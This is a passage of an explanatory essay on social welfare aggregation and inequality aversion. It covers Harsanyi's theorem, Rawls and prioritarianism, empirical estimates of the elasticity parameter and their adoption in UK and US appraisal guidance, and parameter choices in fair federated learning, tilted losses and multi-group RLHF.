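- The overall ranking of gambles follows it too.
- If a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. This is called ex ante Pareto, because it concerns people's prospects before anyone knows the result.

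Under these conditions, the overall ranking has to follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Ex ante Pareto makes the overall score depend only on each person's expected utility. Expected utility theory makes both the score and each person's expected utility linear in the probabilities, so the score has to be a weighted sum of those expected utilities. The theorem doesn't require equal weights. To get them, Harsanyi needs an assumption like anonymity and utilities that are comparable between people.

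A concave function can violate these conditions. For example, two people can each have a utility of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can give both of them 16 or both of them 0. Each prefers the toss, which gives an expected utility of 8. A planner who adds up the square roots of their utilities gets 4.47 from the safe option and an expected 4 from the toss, so she rejects the toss even though both people prefer it. The two people are equally well off under either option, both before and after the toss.

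The online essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this argument to an AI that would combine the preferences of all humanity. It argues that equality is valuable only because people are averse to risk, an aversion their utilities already reflect. Adding a separate term for equality could lead the AI to choose something that every person opposes. One commenter replied that people who dislike a theorem's conclusion can reject one of its premises.

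### Sen and Weymark's reply

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers constructed so that ranking gambles by their expected value matches a person's choices. Sen saw no reason why these numbers should also measure how much well-being the person has. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) restates the objection: expected utility theory starts from an ordering of gambles, but utilitarianism needs a scale that measures the size of differences in well-being.

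The cautious woman's well-being, for example, is the square root of her income, but her choices between gambles follow the logarithm of income, so Harsanyi would use the logarithm as her utility. If everyone is like her, his planner, who calls herself a utilitarian, adds up the logarithms of their incomes. Another planner, who calls herself a prioritarian, measures well-being by the square root of income and sets γ at 1. The two planners rank every distribution in the same way.

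Harsanyi thought that this supported his side. He wrote that if Sen's planner would maximise a sum of these utilities anyway, refusing to call them welfare was a "camouflage operation". Greaves also defends Harsanyi, but she does so by arguing that the dispute is about the meaning of words. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact scale, so there was no independent quantity that Harsanyi could have confused with his utilities.

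On Greaves's view, a value of γ means nothing until someone specifies the scale of well-being. Harsanyi's theorem makes γ zero on his own scale but, for people like the cautious woman, 1 on the square-root scale. On both scales, the planner has to be exactly as averse to inequality between people as those people are to risk in their own lives.

The disagreement has practical consequences if a planner is more averse to inequality than the people affected are to risk. She might set γ at 2 on the square-root scale when their own caution supports only 1. She will then sometimes reject a gamble that everyone prefers, and renaming the scale will not remove the conflict. Most prioritarians who want to go beyond people's own caution therefore have to say which of Harsanyi's conditions they reject.

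### Prioritarians and risk

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave prioritarianism its modern form. Because the view doesn't rely on comparisons between people, it avoids what he called the levelling-down objection. Reducing Persons 2 and 3 in option A to Person 1's level would make everyone equal at 2, and an egalitarian who values equality for its own sake has to say this is better in one respect. For a prioritarian it isn't better in any respect, since nobody gains. With the power mean at p = 0, the score falls from 6.21 to 2, although Atkinson's index of inequality improves from 0.22 to zero.

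Parfit's view gives the sum of a concave function a clear rationale when outcomes are certain. Under risk, prioritarians have to decide whether to apply the function to people's prospects (ex ante) or to the outcomes they might end up with (ex post). A second gamble shows the difference. In this one, the coin gives 16 to one of the two people and 0 to the other. With p = 0.5, and with every score expressed in units of utility, the possible methods give these results:

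| Method | 5 each for certain | Both get 16 or both get 0 | One gets 16, the other 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of expected utilities | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Ex ante: power mean of expected utilities | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Ex post: expected sum of square roots | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected value of the power mean | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The ex ante method respects everyone's preferences about gambles. But it selects the gamble between winner and loser even though either result would score 4 once known, which is less than the safe option scores. It therefore violates the axiom of Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos that a rule should not reverse its choice only because the result of a gamble is not yet known.

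The ex post method satisfies that axiom but violates ex ante Pareto. Greaves notes that Adler and Chris Sanchirico, among others, found principled reasons to reject ex ante Pareto. She also cites Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who argue that planners should decide as they would with full information. The planner knows the second gamble will leave someone with nothing, and she would refuse it if she knew who. This argument does little to justify refusing the first gamble, in which nobody gains at another's expense.

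A planner who maximizes the expected value of the power mean accepts the first gamble and rejects the second. Raising the average to the power 1/p, the final step of the power mean, doesn't affect how outcomes that are certain are ranked, but it changes the result here. But this rule gives up separability, because the planner's attitude to a risk that some people face now depends on how well off everyone else is.

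The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's planner cannot value a fair chance. If she is indifferent between giving a benefit to one person and giving it to another, expected utility theory implies that she is equally indifferent between either choice and tossing a coin, although the toss would give both people a chance. The philosopher John Broome added that a toss in which both win or both lose seems better still, because it offers the same chances and never produces inequality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is quite hard to construct a criterion that fits both judgements. In the example, the ex ante method fits Diamond's and the expected power mean fits Broome's.

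Diamond's problem also came up in the comments on the essay about AI, where one commenter imagined two agents who want incompatible futures and would each have a 30 percent chance of winning a fight. An AI that had to leave neither agent worse off than fighting would need to prefer a coin toss between the two futures to either future for certain, which expected utility theory forbids.

Public institutions don't always follow one approach. Manski observes that democracies usually insist on equal treatment ex post. For example, Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal tax. But the United States also selects people at random for tax audits and jury service, and it held a draft lottery during the Vietnam War. These methods give people equal chances and then treat them differently.

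### Why Rawls rejected averaging and adjustable trade-offs

Rawls objected to averaging because it applies to a whole society a method of choice that suits one person. Someone may reasonably accept a painful year in exchange for better years later, since she gets the benefit herself. When the loss and the gain fall on different people, the loser gets nothing in return. Rawls also denied that people behind the veil of ignorance would have grounds for assuming, as Harsanyi's average requires, that they have an equal chance of occupying every position.

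Rawls also did not accept that every satisfaction should count. In a passage that Gravel and colleagues quote, he writes that "the interests requiring the violation of justice have no value". If part of Person 3's utility comes from exploiting Person 1, that part still counts at every setting of p. Raising ε reduces its weight, but only because Person 3 is well off.

An intermediate setting would not have satisfied Rawls either. In *A Theory of Justice* he considers people who balance total welfare against equality by intuition and could draw curves showing how much of one they would trade for the other. He concedes that such a view may be correct, but he objects that it offers no principle for choosing the weights, and that people's judgements about them are likely to reflect custom and their own interests. He therefore tried to rank principles by priority wherever he could, so that fewer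 questions would depend on weights.

A prioritarian can reply that an order of priority is itself an extreme choice of weights. Maximin in effect gives everyone above the bottom a weight of zero. Rawls's defence, that basic institutions link the interests of different groups, does not apply to a formula that ranks arbitrary lists of utilities.

### Between utilitarianism and Rawls

Descriptions of these formulas often place Rawls at one end of the range. Layard and Oparina, for example, say that an infinite parameter gives his "extremely egalitarian position". Maximin differs from Rawls's theory, however. A high but finite parameter is also close to absolute priority for the worst-off only in some choices, though these descriptions can suggest that it is in general.

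Suppose that the worst-off person's utility falls from 2 to 1 while other people's rises from 10 to 10.1. The power mean's verdict depends on how many others gain:

| ε | Gainers needed to outweigh the loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 11 |
| 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 506 |
| 6 | About 2 million |
| Infinite (maximin) | No number is enough |

If the number of people is fixed, a high enough ε protects the worst-off person from this loss. But at any finite ε, small gains to enough people outweigh the loss, and raising ε only increases the number of people needed.

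The number of people who gain matters more than the size of each person's gain. When ε is above 1, each person has what Fleurbaey and Zambrano call a protected share of income, which no gain to one other person, however large, can justify taking. This share shrinks as more people gain. If everyone starts with the same income and k people gain, the protected share is (k + 1)^(1/(1−ε)). At ε = 2, it is half when one person gains, a third when two gain and 1 percent when 99 gain.

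Fleurbaey and Zambrano present this protection as a reason to choose a higher aversion to income inequality, but the protection need not come from γ. A utilitarian with η = 2 also has an ε of 2 and protects half of the income. At this η, utility has an upper limit, so even a billionaire's gain adds only a limited amount to the sum. The same utilitarian offers no such protection if the list contains utilities instead of incomes.

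*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) shows that a formula satisfying Dalton's principle of populations, under which copying everyone equally changes nothing, can refuse these trades only by going all the way to maximin. It would then have to favour a tiny gain to the worst-off even when any number of well-off people lose a great deal. The power mean satisfies Dalton's principle, so at every finite setting it has to let tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off.

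### Theory, compromise or moral uncertainty

Prioritarians can believe that gains to the worse off really do matter more by some amount, and treat an intermediate value of γ as an estimate of that amount. Critics find it odd that morality should contain a number like 1.3, but prioritarians can answer that zero and infinity are also values of γ and need a defence too. The objection that γ changes with the scale used to measure well-being is harder to answer. A moral theory that includes a value of γ must also include a way of measuring well-being, and few prioritarians would claim that either is exact.

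The value of ε can also be a compromise between people who disagree. Suppose half of a committee favours the average and the other half favours an ε of 6. Among the three original options, the first half prefers A and the second half prefers C, while both rank B second. Setting ε at 2 selects B. The committee may have good reasons to accept B, but presenting ε = 2 as its view of fairness would be misleading, because no member thinks B is the best option. The compromise should also change when the committee's membership changes.

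Layard and Oparina treat the parameter in roughly this way when they estimate it by median regression, in line with the idea that the median voter's view should decide. In an earlier draft of his paper, Manski describes Harsanyi's and Rawls's thought experiments as attempts to show that people ought to agree on how to combine preferences. If those arguments had persuaded everyone, no compromise would be needed.

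A single person may also choose an intermediate value because she is unsure which theory is right. Suppose she gives utilitarianism a 60 percent probability and maximin 40 percent, and weights each theory's score by its probability. The result is a mix of the mean and the minimum with t = 0.4, not a power mean or a soft minimum. It ranks B first, with a score of 6.2.

That result depends on how she compares the theories' scores. If utilitarianism scores options by total utility instead of average utility, its ranking of A, B and C stays the same, but the differences between its scores are three times as large. With the same probabilities, A now wins with 15.2 against 14.6 for B. Neither theory includes a conversion between its units and the other's, so she has to choose one herself, and her choice matters as much as her probabilities.

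Parliamentary models of moral uncertainty instead give each theory delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do, which avoids adding up scores from different theories. In the discussion of the essay about AI, its author guessed that such a parliament would not follow expected utility theory. If so, Harsanyi's theorem would not apply to the parliament's decisions, which need not match any fixed weighted sum of people's utilities.

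## Values that have been measured and adopted

Economists have estimated aggregation parameters from life-satisfaction surveys, tax laws, savings, insurance purchases and hypothetical choices. Estimates for income range from about 0.1 to above 3, and a survey about health in England gave a value of nearly 11. Much of this spread arises because the methods measure different things:

| Method | What it measures | Typical estimates |
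|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction at different incomes | η, the falling value of extra income | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Steepness of income tax | Inequality aversion over income, if taxes aim at equal sacrifice | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Response of savings to interest rates | Willingness to shift spending between years | 1.6 |
| Insurance purchases | Risk aversion | 2.2 |
| Leaky-bucket questions | Inequality aversion over income | 0.1 to 0.5 |
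| Choices between imagined societies | Risk aversion, inequality aversion or a mixture | 2 to above 3 |
| Choices between health programmes | Inequality aversion over years of healthy life | 11 |

### Life satisfaction

Researchers can estimate η by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives and measuring how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as income rises. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. It treated each answer as a direct measure of utility and chose the η that best fitted the relationship between answers and income. The six estimates lay between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a report for the UK Treasury, gives the British figure as 1.32, with a confidence interval that includes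 1.

If η were 1, every doubling of income would add the same amount of satisfaction. At 1.26, each doubling adds about 16 percent less than the one before.

The result depends on how people use the answer scale. Suppose satisfaction scores rise with the logarithm of income. If a step from 5 to 6 represents the same gain in well-being as a step from 8 to 9, η is 1. But people may be reluctant to give very high scores, in which case the higher step represents a larger gain. In the extreme case where well-being grows exponentially with the score, well-being is proportional to income and η is zero. Layard and his co-authors found a small bias of this kind, which lowered their estimate to 1.24.

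This method measures only η and provides no information about γ, the extra priority for people whose well-being is low.

### Taxes, savings and insurance

Tax laws provide an estimate if we assume that a government wants every taxpayer to lose the same amount of utility. For someone with income y who pays tax T, this means that u(y) − u(y − T) is the same at every income. With the standard utility function, η then follows from two tax rates:

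η = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate)

For example, a tax that takes 20 percent of someone's income, and 30 percent of any extra pound, implies an η of 1.60. A flat tax implies an η of exactly 1, whatever its rate, because losing the same percentage of income is an equal sacrifice when utility is logarithmic.

Freeman and Groom rely on earlier work by Groom and David Maddison, who estimated the parameter at 1.515 from a recent UK tax schedule and at about 1.57 from schedules between 1949 and 2010. The review treats these figures as relatively direct evidence of a society's values, because tax schedules come out of a political process and last for years. But governments also design taxes to raise revenue, preserve incentives to work and satisfy political allies.

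The assumption of equal sacrifice matters even more. For any positive η, a utilitarian government that could ignore incentives would tax the richest until everyone had the same after-tax income. The figure of 1.5 therefore describes the UK Parliament's values only if Parliament believes in equal sacrifice, and nobody knows whether it does.

Savings provide another estimate of η. In the standard model, when the real interest rate rises by one percentage point, households postpone enough spending to raise its annual growth by 1/η points. Groom and Maddison estimated η at 1.58 from UK data, which implies an increase of about 0.63 points. This estimate reflects how willing people are to let their own spending vary from year to year, but also borrowing limits, taxes and the age of the population. Their estimate from insurance purchases, 2.19, measures risk aversion, and Freeman and Groom consider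 it one of the less direct sources for public policy.

Groom and Maddison's pooled estimate from all the methods was 1.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.44 to 1.61. Leaving out insurance lowered it only to 1.51. They could not reject the hypothesis that every method measures the same number, but this is much weaker evidence than showing that the methods do. For example, the tax estimate exceeds the life-satisfaction estimate by about 0.2. If the first measures total aversion to income inequality and the second measures η, the difference might reflect some concern for inequality of well-being, but the margins of error are wide enough that it might also be chance.

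### Questions about redistribution

Surveys based on Okun's leaky bucket ask people how much of a transfer they would be willing to lose. The answers measure ε for income, which combines η and γ. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put such questions to students in Australia and Israel and found typical values of only about 0.1 to 0.2. Someone with an ε of 0.2 would accept losing at most 13 percent of a small transfer from one person to another with half the income.

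Other researchers ask people to choose between imaginary societies. In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) asked Swedish students to choose on behalf of an imaginary grandchild. In some questions the grandchild could end up anywhere in the income distribution, as behind a veil of ignorance, and the median answer implied a risk aversion between 2 and 3. Other questions fixed the grandchild's income and varied only the inequality around it. Most students would give up some of the grandchild's income for a more equal society, so they cared about inequality for reasons other than the risk of being poor.

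In *A 'Leaky Bucket' in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) used both approaches in a single national survey in Finland. Answers to the leaky-bucket question implied an ε below 0.5, but choices between wage distributions implied one above 3. When one person has twice the other's income, an ε below 0.5 means accepting a leak of less than 29 percent in a transfer from the richer to the poorer, and an ε above 3 means accepting a leak of more than 87 percent.

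The two questions describe redistribution differently. In the leaky-bucket question, a richer person loses money and part of it disappears, so people may object to the waste or feel that she is entitled to keep her income. In a choice between two complete wage distributions, nobody loses anything. A supporter of redistribution could cite the second result and an opponent the first, even though both results describe the views of the same population.

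### Health inequality in England

*Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria, Cookson and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 246 members of the public online. Respondents compared health programmes that would help the richest and poorest fifths of the population by different amounts. The trade-offs they accepted implied a median ε of 10.95 for Atkinson's function and a median λ of 0.15 for the soft minimum, with health measured in years.

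People in the poorest fifth could expect about 62 years of healthy life, compared with 74 in the richest fifth. With a parameter of 10.95, Atkinson's function gives a small health gain for the poorest fifth (74/62)^10.95, or 6.9, times the weight of the same gain for the richest. With a parameter of 0.15, the soft minimum gives it exp(0.15 × 12), or 6.0, times the weight, so the two functions give the poorest fifth similar priority despite their very different parameters.

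An ε of 10.95 would be absurd for income. In Okun's example, where one family has nine times the income of the other, it would make an extra dollar count about 28 billion times as much for the poorer family. The respondents were judging a much smaller ratio, since the richest fifth had only 19 percent more healthy years than the poorest. An income-based ε of 1.3 gives a weight of 7 only when one person has about 4.5 times the other's income.

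The choice of zero also affects the estimate. If we count only healthy years after the age of 50, the two groups have 12 and 24 years. An ε of about 2.8 then produces the same weight of 6.9, so the parameter falls by three quarters even though the respondents' values have not changed.

Health surveys have an advantage over questions about income because the diminishing value of extra money cannot explain why people favour the group with fewer healthy years. If a healthy year is equally valuable to everyone, the answers measure something close to γ. But the 2017 survey compared rich and poor groups, and respondents may have wanted to compensate the poor for their low incomes as well as their worse health. *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Doorslaer, 2024) separated these motives in an experiment with 337 UK adults. The median participant was strongly averse to inequality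 in health alone, and more so when the people in worse health were also poorer.

### The chooser's stake and the recipients

Whose money or health is at stake also makes a difference. Someone choosing a society behind a veil of ignorance is partly protecting herself, while someone answering a leaky-bucket question is usually an observer. The effect can be large in discounting, where Freeman and Groom report that private choices over short periods can imply annual rates of around 30 percent, but that people express much lower rates when asked about decisions for society.

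Estimates of inequality aversion also depend on who the recipients are. Those from domestic taxes usually lie between 1 and 2, whereas those from foreign aid can be below 1. One explanation is that governments give less weight to foreigners at any income. Because the formula doesn't include nationality, this lower weight would appear as low aversion to inequality. This is simpler than the literal reading of the aid figures, which is that donors care less about inequality when income gaps are largest.

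Experts also disagree about η. In a survey of specialists by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, the mean recommendation was about 1.35, but the median and the most common answer were both 1. In a later survey of philosophers, the median was 1.25. These are opinions about what value to use, and some experts may recommend 1 partly because it gives logarithmic utility, which is simple and familiar.

### Values adopted in the United Kingdom

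HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* tells officials how to compare the costs and benefits of spending proposals. Its February 2026 edition lets them give more weight to money that goes to poorer groups:

welfare weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Officials first adjust incomes for household size and composition. If they use weights, they must present the weighted results alongside the unweighted ones.

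HM Treasury describes the value of 1.3 as an estimate of the elasticity of marginal utility, "based on a review of international evidence". The weights are therefore utilitarian and give no further priority to people with low well-being.

The weights for a person on half the median income, a fifth of it or twice as much are as follows:

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Half the median | A fifth of the median | Twice the median |
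|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | UK discounting guidance, February 2026 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | Proposal of the 2026 UK review | 2.38 | 7.48 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 | UK distributional weights, February 2026 | 2.46 | 8.10 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 | US federal guidance, 2023 | 2.64 | 9.52 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | Pooled UK estimate, rounded | 2.83 | 11.18 | 0.35 |

The small difference between 1.25 and 1.3 can change a decision. Suppose a programme gives £1 million to people on half the median income and costs people on the median £2.4 million. With an exponent of 1.3, the benefit is worth £2.46 million and the programme passes. With 1.25, it is worth £2.38 million and the programme fails. Without weights, the programme shows a net loss of £1.4 million. For most programmes, the choice between these two exponents would not change the decision, but the choice to use weights at all often would.

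The Treasury also used η to compare people living at different times, but with another value. According to HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), issued the same month, the annual discount rate is the sum of three parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + catastrophic risk + η × growth in consumption

3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + 1.0 × 2.0%

The last part reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, which makes an extra pound worth less to them. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the average person in 30 years will consume 1.81 times as much as today. With η = 1, this alone reduces the weight of that person's extra pound to 0.55. Under the Green Book's distributional formula, someone alive today with 1.81 times the median income gets a weight of 0.46. The government therefore treated the same gap in living standards differently depending on whether it was between people alive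 today or between generations.

Using 1.3 in both places would have raised the discount rate to 4.1 percent. A benefit of £100 in 30 years would then be worth about £30 today instead of £36. A higher η helps poor people alive now but reduces the value of investments for future generations if they are expected to be richer.

HM Treasury kept η at 1.0, the figure in its own 2003 guidance, though the evidence it cited hardly supported that choice. The two estimates it listed from new research were both higher: 1.3 from Layard and his co-authors, and 1.5 from Groom and Maddison. For benefits to health and life, the Treasury left out the growth term because it held that an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. The health discount rate was therefore 1.5 percent.

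Freeman and Groom reviewed these values at the Treasury's request. Their online survey was open to anyone but publicised mainly to academics. The median respondent recommended an η of 1, and the median among experts was 1.4. One respondent who wanted to keep the value at 1 called it a "rather arbitrary number". Others wanted 1.5, and one thought 0.8 was probably more accurate.

The review recommended 1.25. This is below every UK estimate from taxes, savings, insurance or life satisfaction that it lists, so expert opinion must have lowered the figure. Freeman and Groom justify the compromise partly by noting that some of the higher estimates measure private behaviour, such as buying insurance. They also cite theoretical work on fairness between generations, where two versions of the principle that no generation should envy another support values of 1 and 2. A value between 1 and 2 is reasonable,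 but the evidence does not favour 1.25 over 1.3 or 1.4.

They also recommended using 1.25 for distributional weights. They accept that aversion to inequality between people and the falling value of consumption over time are different concepts, but use the same value for both to simplify the guidance. This would make the Treasury's treatment of present and future people more consistent, but an empirical estimate of η would then represent several things at once. Revising it because of new evidence on savings would also change the priority given to poor households today.

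The reviewers had full control over their report, but ministers decided what to adopt. The review warns officials against hiding ethical judgements in a technical formula, and quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta's view that social ethics has an "irremediably democratic element". It also recommends that officials not test how their results change with the discount rate. Omitting these tests would make appraisals simpler and harder to manipulate, but readers of an individual appraisal would not see how much the result depended on η.

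In autumn 2026 the government cut the main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The new rate does not show which value of η ministers prefer, because several values could have led to it. With η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5 percent, Freeman and Groom's formula gave 2.375 percent. Freeman and Groom subtracted half a percentage point for the possibility of rare disasters, compared the result with bond yields, surveys and other countries' practice, and settled on 2 percent. They then added 1 percentage point for the risk of public projects.

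### The United States

US federal agencies analyse regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to describe separately who gained and who lost from a regulation. In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB issued a revision that let agencies also weight costs and benefits by income. OMB judged 1.4 to be a reasonable estimate of η for this purpose, so a dollar for someone on half the median income counted as $2.64. Agencies that used these weights also had to report unweighted results.

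OMB set its main discount rate at 2 percent, based on the returns on government bonds, rather than calculating it from the η of 1.4. The US therefore avoided the UK's open conflict between two values of η, but its guidance still relied on different kinds of evidence, basing the weights on research into how income affects well-being and the discount rate on the returns investors accepted in the market.

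The weights lasted just over a year. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on deregulation directing OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version, though the evidence about η had not changed in that time.

Returning to unweighted totals was still an ethical choice, because counting every dollar equally sets the exponent η to zero, a value that none of the methods for measuring it supports. Defenders of unweighted totals can argue that regulations should maximise total benefits and that taxes should deal with inequality. But this approach helps the people who lose from a regulation only if the government actually compensates them.

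### Applying these values to utilities

All of these estimates concern income or health. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) comes closer to testing how people think utilities themselves should be combined. The researchers described groups with conflicting preferences and asked participants to judge possible compromises, some with the highest sum of utilities and others with the highest product. Participants strongly preferred those with the highest product. The researchers also tested large language models, whose judgements differed from the participants'.

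The experiment is evidence against simple addition, at least in the situations it describes, but it leaves most of the range below 1 open. It does not establish that p = 0, even though the product ranks options as the geometric mean does, because a choice between two rules cannot identify an exponent. Among the three original options, A has the highest sum and B the highest product. Someone who prefers B to A could have any exponent below about 0.33, including one so low that she would like C even more.

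The ranking by product changes with the zero point, so participants' support for it applies only to the scale the researchers used for the groups' preferences.

Applying the other measured values to the three options gives equally unstable results:

| Measured value | Best option on the original scale | Best option after adding 10 to every utility |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1.3, from the Green Book | B | A |
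| ε = 10.95, from the English health survey | C | B |
| λ = 0.15, from the same survey | B | B |

The last two rows are based on the same 246 people's answers but lead to different choices on the original scale. The two parameters imply similar weights for healthy lifespans of 62 and 74 years, but for utilities of 2 and 12, one implies a weight of about 330 million and the other about 4.5. The λ of 0.15 applies to years of healthy life, and the survey doesn't show how many points of utility correspond to a year.

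A value measured for income can also be wrong for utilities even when the scale is meaningful. If a government department scores options by each person's life satisfaction, applying the Green Book's 1.3 to those scores would be double counting. The evidence behind the 1.3 measures η, so it would support a plain average of the scores.

The estimates are most useful when a system distributes what the researchers studied. An exponent of 1.3 is a defensible starting point for weighing gains in household income in the UK, and the health survey can inform decisions about healthy years of life. Neither can justify an exponent for the errors of a machine-learning model or for ratings on a scale that its designers invented. People would first have to judge trade-offs between those errors or ratings, and the resulting parameter would apply only to the scale used in the questions.

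## How the parameter is set in systems that optimise welfare

In machine learning, researchers often set the aggregation parameter by trial and error. They train a model at several settings and keep the setting that performs best on data held back from training. Their choice depends on how they measure performance, which can include an unstated judgement about whose losses matter.

### q-fair federated learning

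Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapted the network engineers' alpha-fairness to federated learning, where a low average loss can hide devices on which the shared model works badly. Their method, q-fair federated learning, chooses the model that minimises

s₁F₁^(q+1)/(q+1) + … + s_mF_m^(q+1)/(q+1)

where F_k is the model's loss on device k and s_k is typically that device's share of the data. This is equivalent to a power mean of losses with exponent q + 1, so q = 0 gives the average. If two devices hold equal amounts of data and one has twice the other's loss, it gets 2^q times the weight.

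The researchers tried nine values of q, from 0.001 to 15, on each of four datasets. They considered only values that kept average accuracy within 1 percent of its level at q = 0, and picked the one that most reduced the variance of accuracy between devices. The accuracy figures here, in percent, come from separate test data:

| Dataset | Chosen q | Weight for twice the loss | Average accuracy, q = 0 and chosen q | Worst tenth of devices, q = 0 and chosen q |
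|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 1 | 2 | 80.8, 79.0 | 18.8, 31.1 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 32 | 87.3, 87.7 | 43.0, 69.9 |
| Tweets | 1 | 2 | 65.1, 66.5 | 15.9, 23.0 |
| Shakespeare's plays | 0.001 | 1.0007 | 51.1, 52.1 | 39.7, 42.1 |

The same procedure gave badly served devices strong priority in the vehicle data and almost none in the Shakespeare data. It set the same limit in every dataset on how far average accuracy could fall in exchange for more equal accuracy. Li and colleagues wanted to keep the average "the same (or similar)", which they interpreted as a limit of 1 percent. A limit of 3 percent might have led to a higher q. Even the 1 percent limit did not guarantee a small drop, and average accuracy on the simulated test data fell by 1.8 points.

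Using variance is also open to objection, because it falls when the best-served devices get worse. In the Shakespeare data, accuracy on the best tenth of devices fell from 72.9 to 69.0 percent.

Extra weight on large losses helps the people for whom the model's predictions are worst, and they may not be badly off in any other way. In another experiment, the researchers divided US census data into people with and without doctorates. Raising q from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.9 to 74.1 percent and lowered it for everyone else from 83.3 to 82.7 percent.

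### Tilted losses

The same four researchers then used the loss form of the soft minimum in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020), where they call its parameter the tilt, t. They use positive values, as Rigobon later did for individual prediction errors, and also negative values, which move the score from the average towards the smallest loss. At t = −2, an example gets 14 percent of the weight of another whose loss is one unit smaller.

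A negative tilt makes sense when large losses come from corrupted data. When the examples are people, it gives the least weight to those whom the model serves worst, contrary to the Pigou–Dalton principle. The formula treats a wrong label and an unusual person the same way. In one experiment with 100 simulated annotators, 80 of whom labelled images at random, a tilt of −2 removed the harm done by the random labels. With real annotators, the same setting could also suppress minority opinions.

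For positive tilts, the researchers tried eight values from 0.1 to 200 and chose between them using held-out data. For negative tilts, they used −2 throughout because the prediction error in their first experiments changed by only 0.08 on average between settings. By comparison, tilting reduced the error by 0.79 when a fifth of the data was corrupted.

Held-out data cannot settle the choice when the measures of success conflict. On a biological dataset with a common class and a rare one, a tilt of 0.1 gave 93.7 percent accuracy overall and 84.0 percent on the rare class. A tilt of 50 gave 92.4 and 91.7 percent. If the classes were groups of people, a team would choose 0.1 to maximise overall accuracy or 50 to maximise accuracy for the rare group. Tuning for overall accuracy also means using a utilitarian standard to decide how far to depart from utilitarianism.

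The value of t is a poor guide to the size of its effect, because t depends on the units of the loss. On the vehicle data, t = 0.1 raised accuracy on the worst tenth of devices from 42 to 71 percent, almost exactly as q = 5 did. Li and colleagues warn that someone who does not understand the dataset could choose a tilt that magnifies the effect of biased or corrupted data.

A follow-up paper, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), described tilting as still not widely used. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) studied negative tilts and proved limits on how far the score on training data can differ from the true risk, even when individual losses have no upper bound. At best, these limits shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. These results help engineers who have already decided to discount large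 losses, but they do not address whose losses may be discounted.

### Language models and people who disagree

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

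When groups of people disagree, developers can learn a separate reward function for each group and then combine them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses the model π that maximises the worst group's result:

min over groups i of (expected reward of group i under π) − β × D(π)

D(π) measures the distance from the original model and β sets the size of the penalty. This method has no exponent to tune because it fixes p at minus infinity to give every group reasonable performance. Park and colleagues (2024) also learned a reward function for each group, but combined these functions with an alpha-fair rule, so the developer must choose alpha.

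Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, allow any exponent up to 1. They combine rewards in a power mean that gives each reward its own importance weight. In their main experiments the rewards represent objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, but the formula can also combine groups. The one earlier method they found for a general exponent required developers to retrain the language model whenever they changed p. Their method avoids this by using models already trained on the separate objectives:

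1. The developer sets a target, c, for the power mean. All combinations of rewards that reach c form the target set.
2. The algorithm estimates the current model's rewards and finds the nearest point in the target set.
3. The direction towards that point gives each objective a simple weight.
4. The algorithm blends the separate models with these weights and repeats the process.

Xiong and Singh tried p = 0.5 and p = −∞. They justify p = −∞ as suitable for someone who wants a model with no obvious drawback on any objective, but they give no reason for 0.5 and leave learning p from people's preferences to future work. The target c also has to be set, and it works like a standard of "good enough" because the method gives no credit for improvement beyond it.

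For p = −∞, they compared their method with MaxMin-RLHF on the lower of two rewards. Their method scored higher when the rewards were harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135), but slightly lower when they were harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146).

Xiong and Singh also let each group have its own exponent for combining objectives. In one test, one group used 0.5 and another used minus infinity. The developer still has to combine the groups, and they suggest either looking for a model that satisfies every group's target or minimising a power mean of the groups' shortfalls. The second method requires choosing another exponent.

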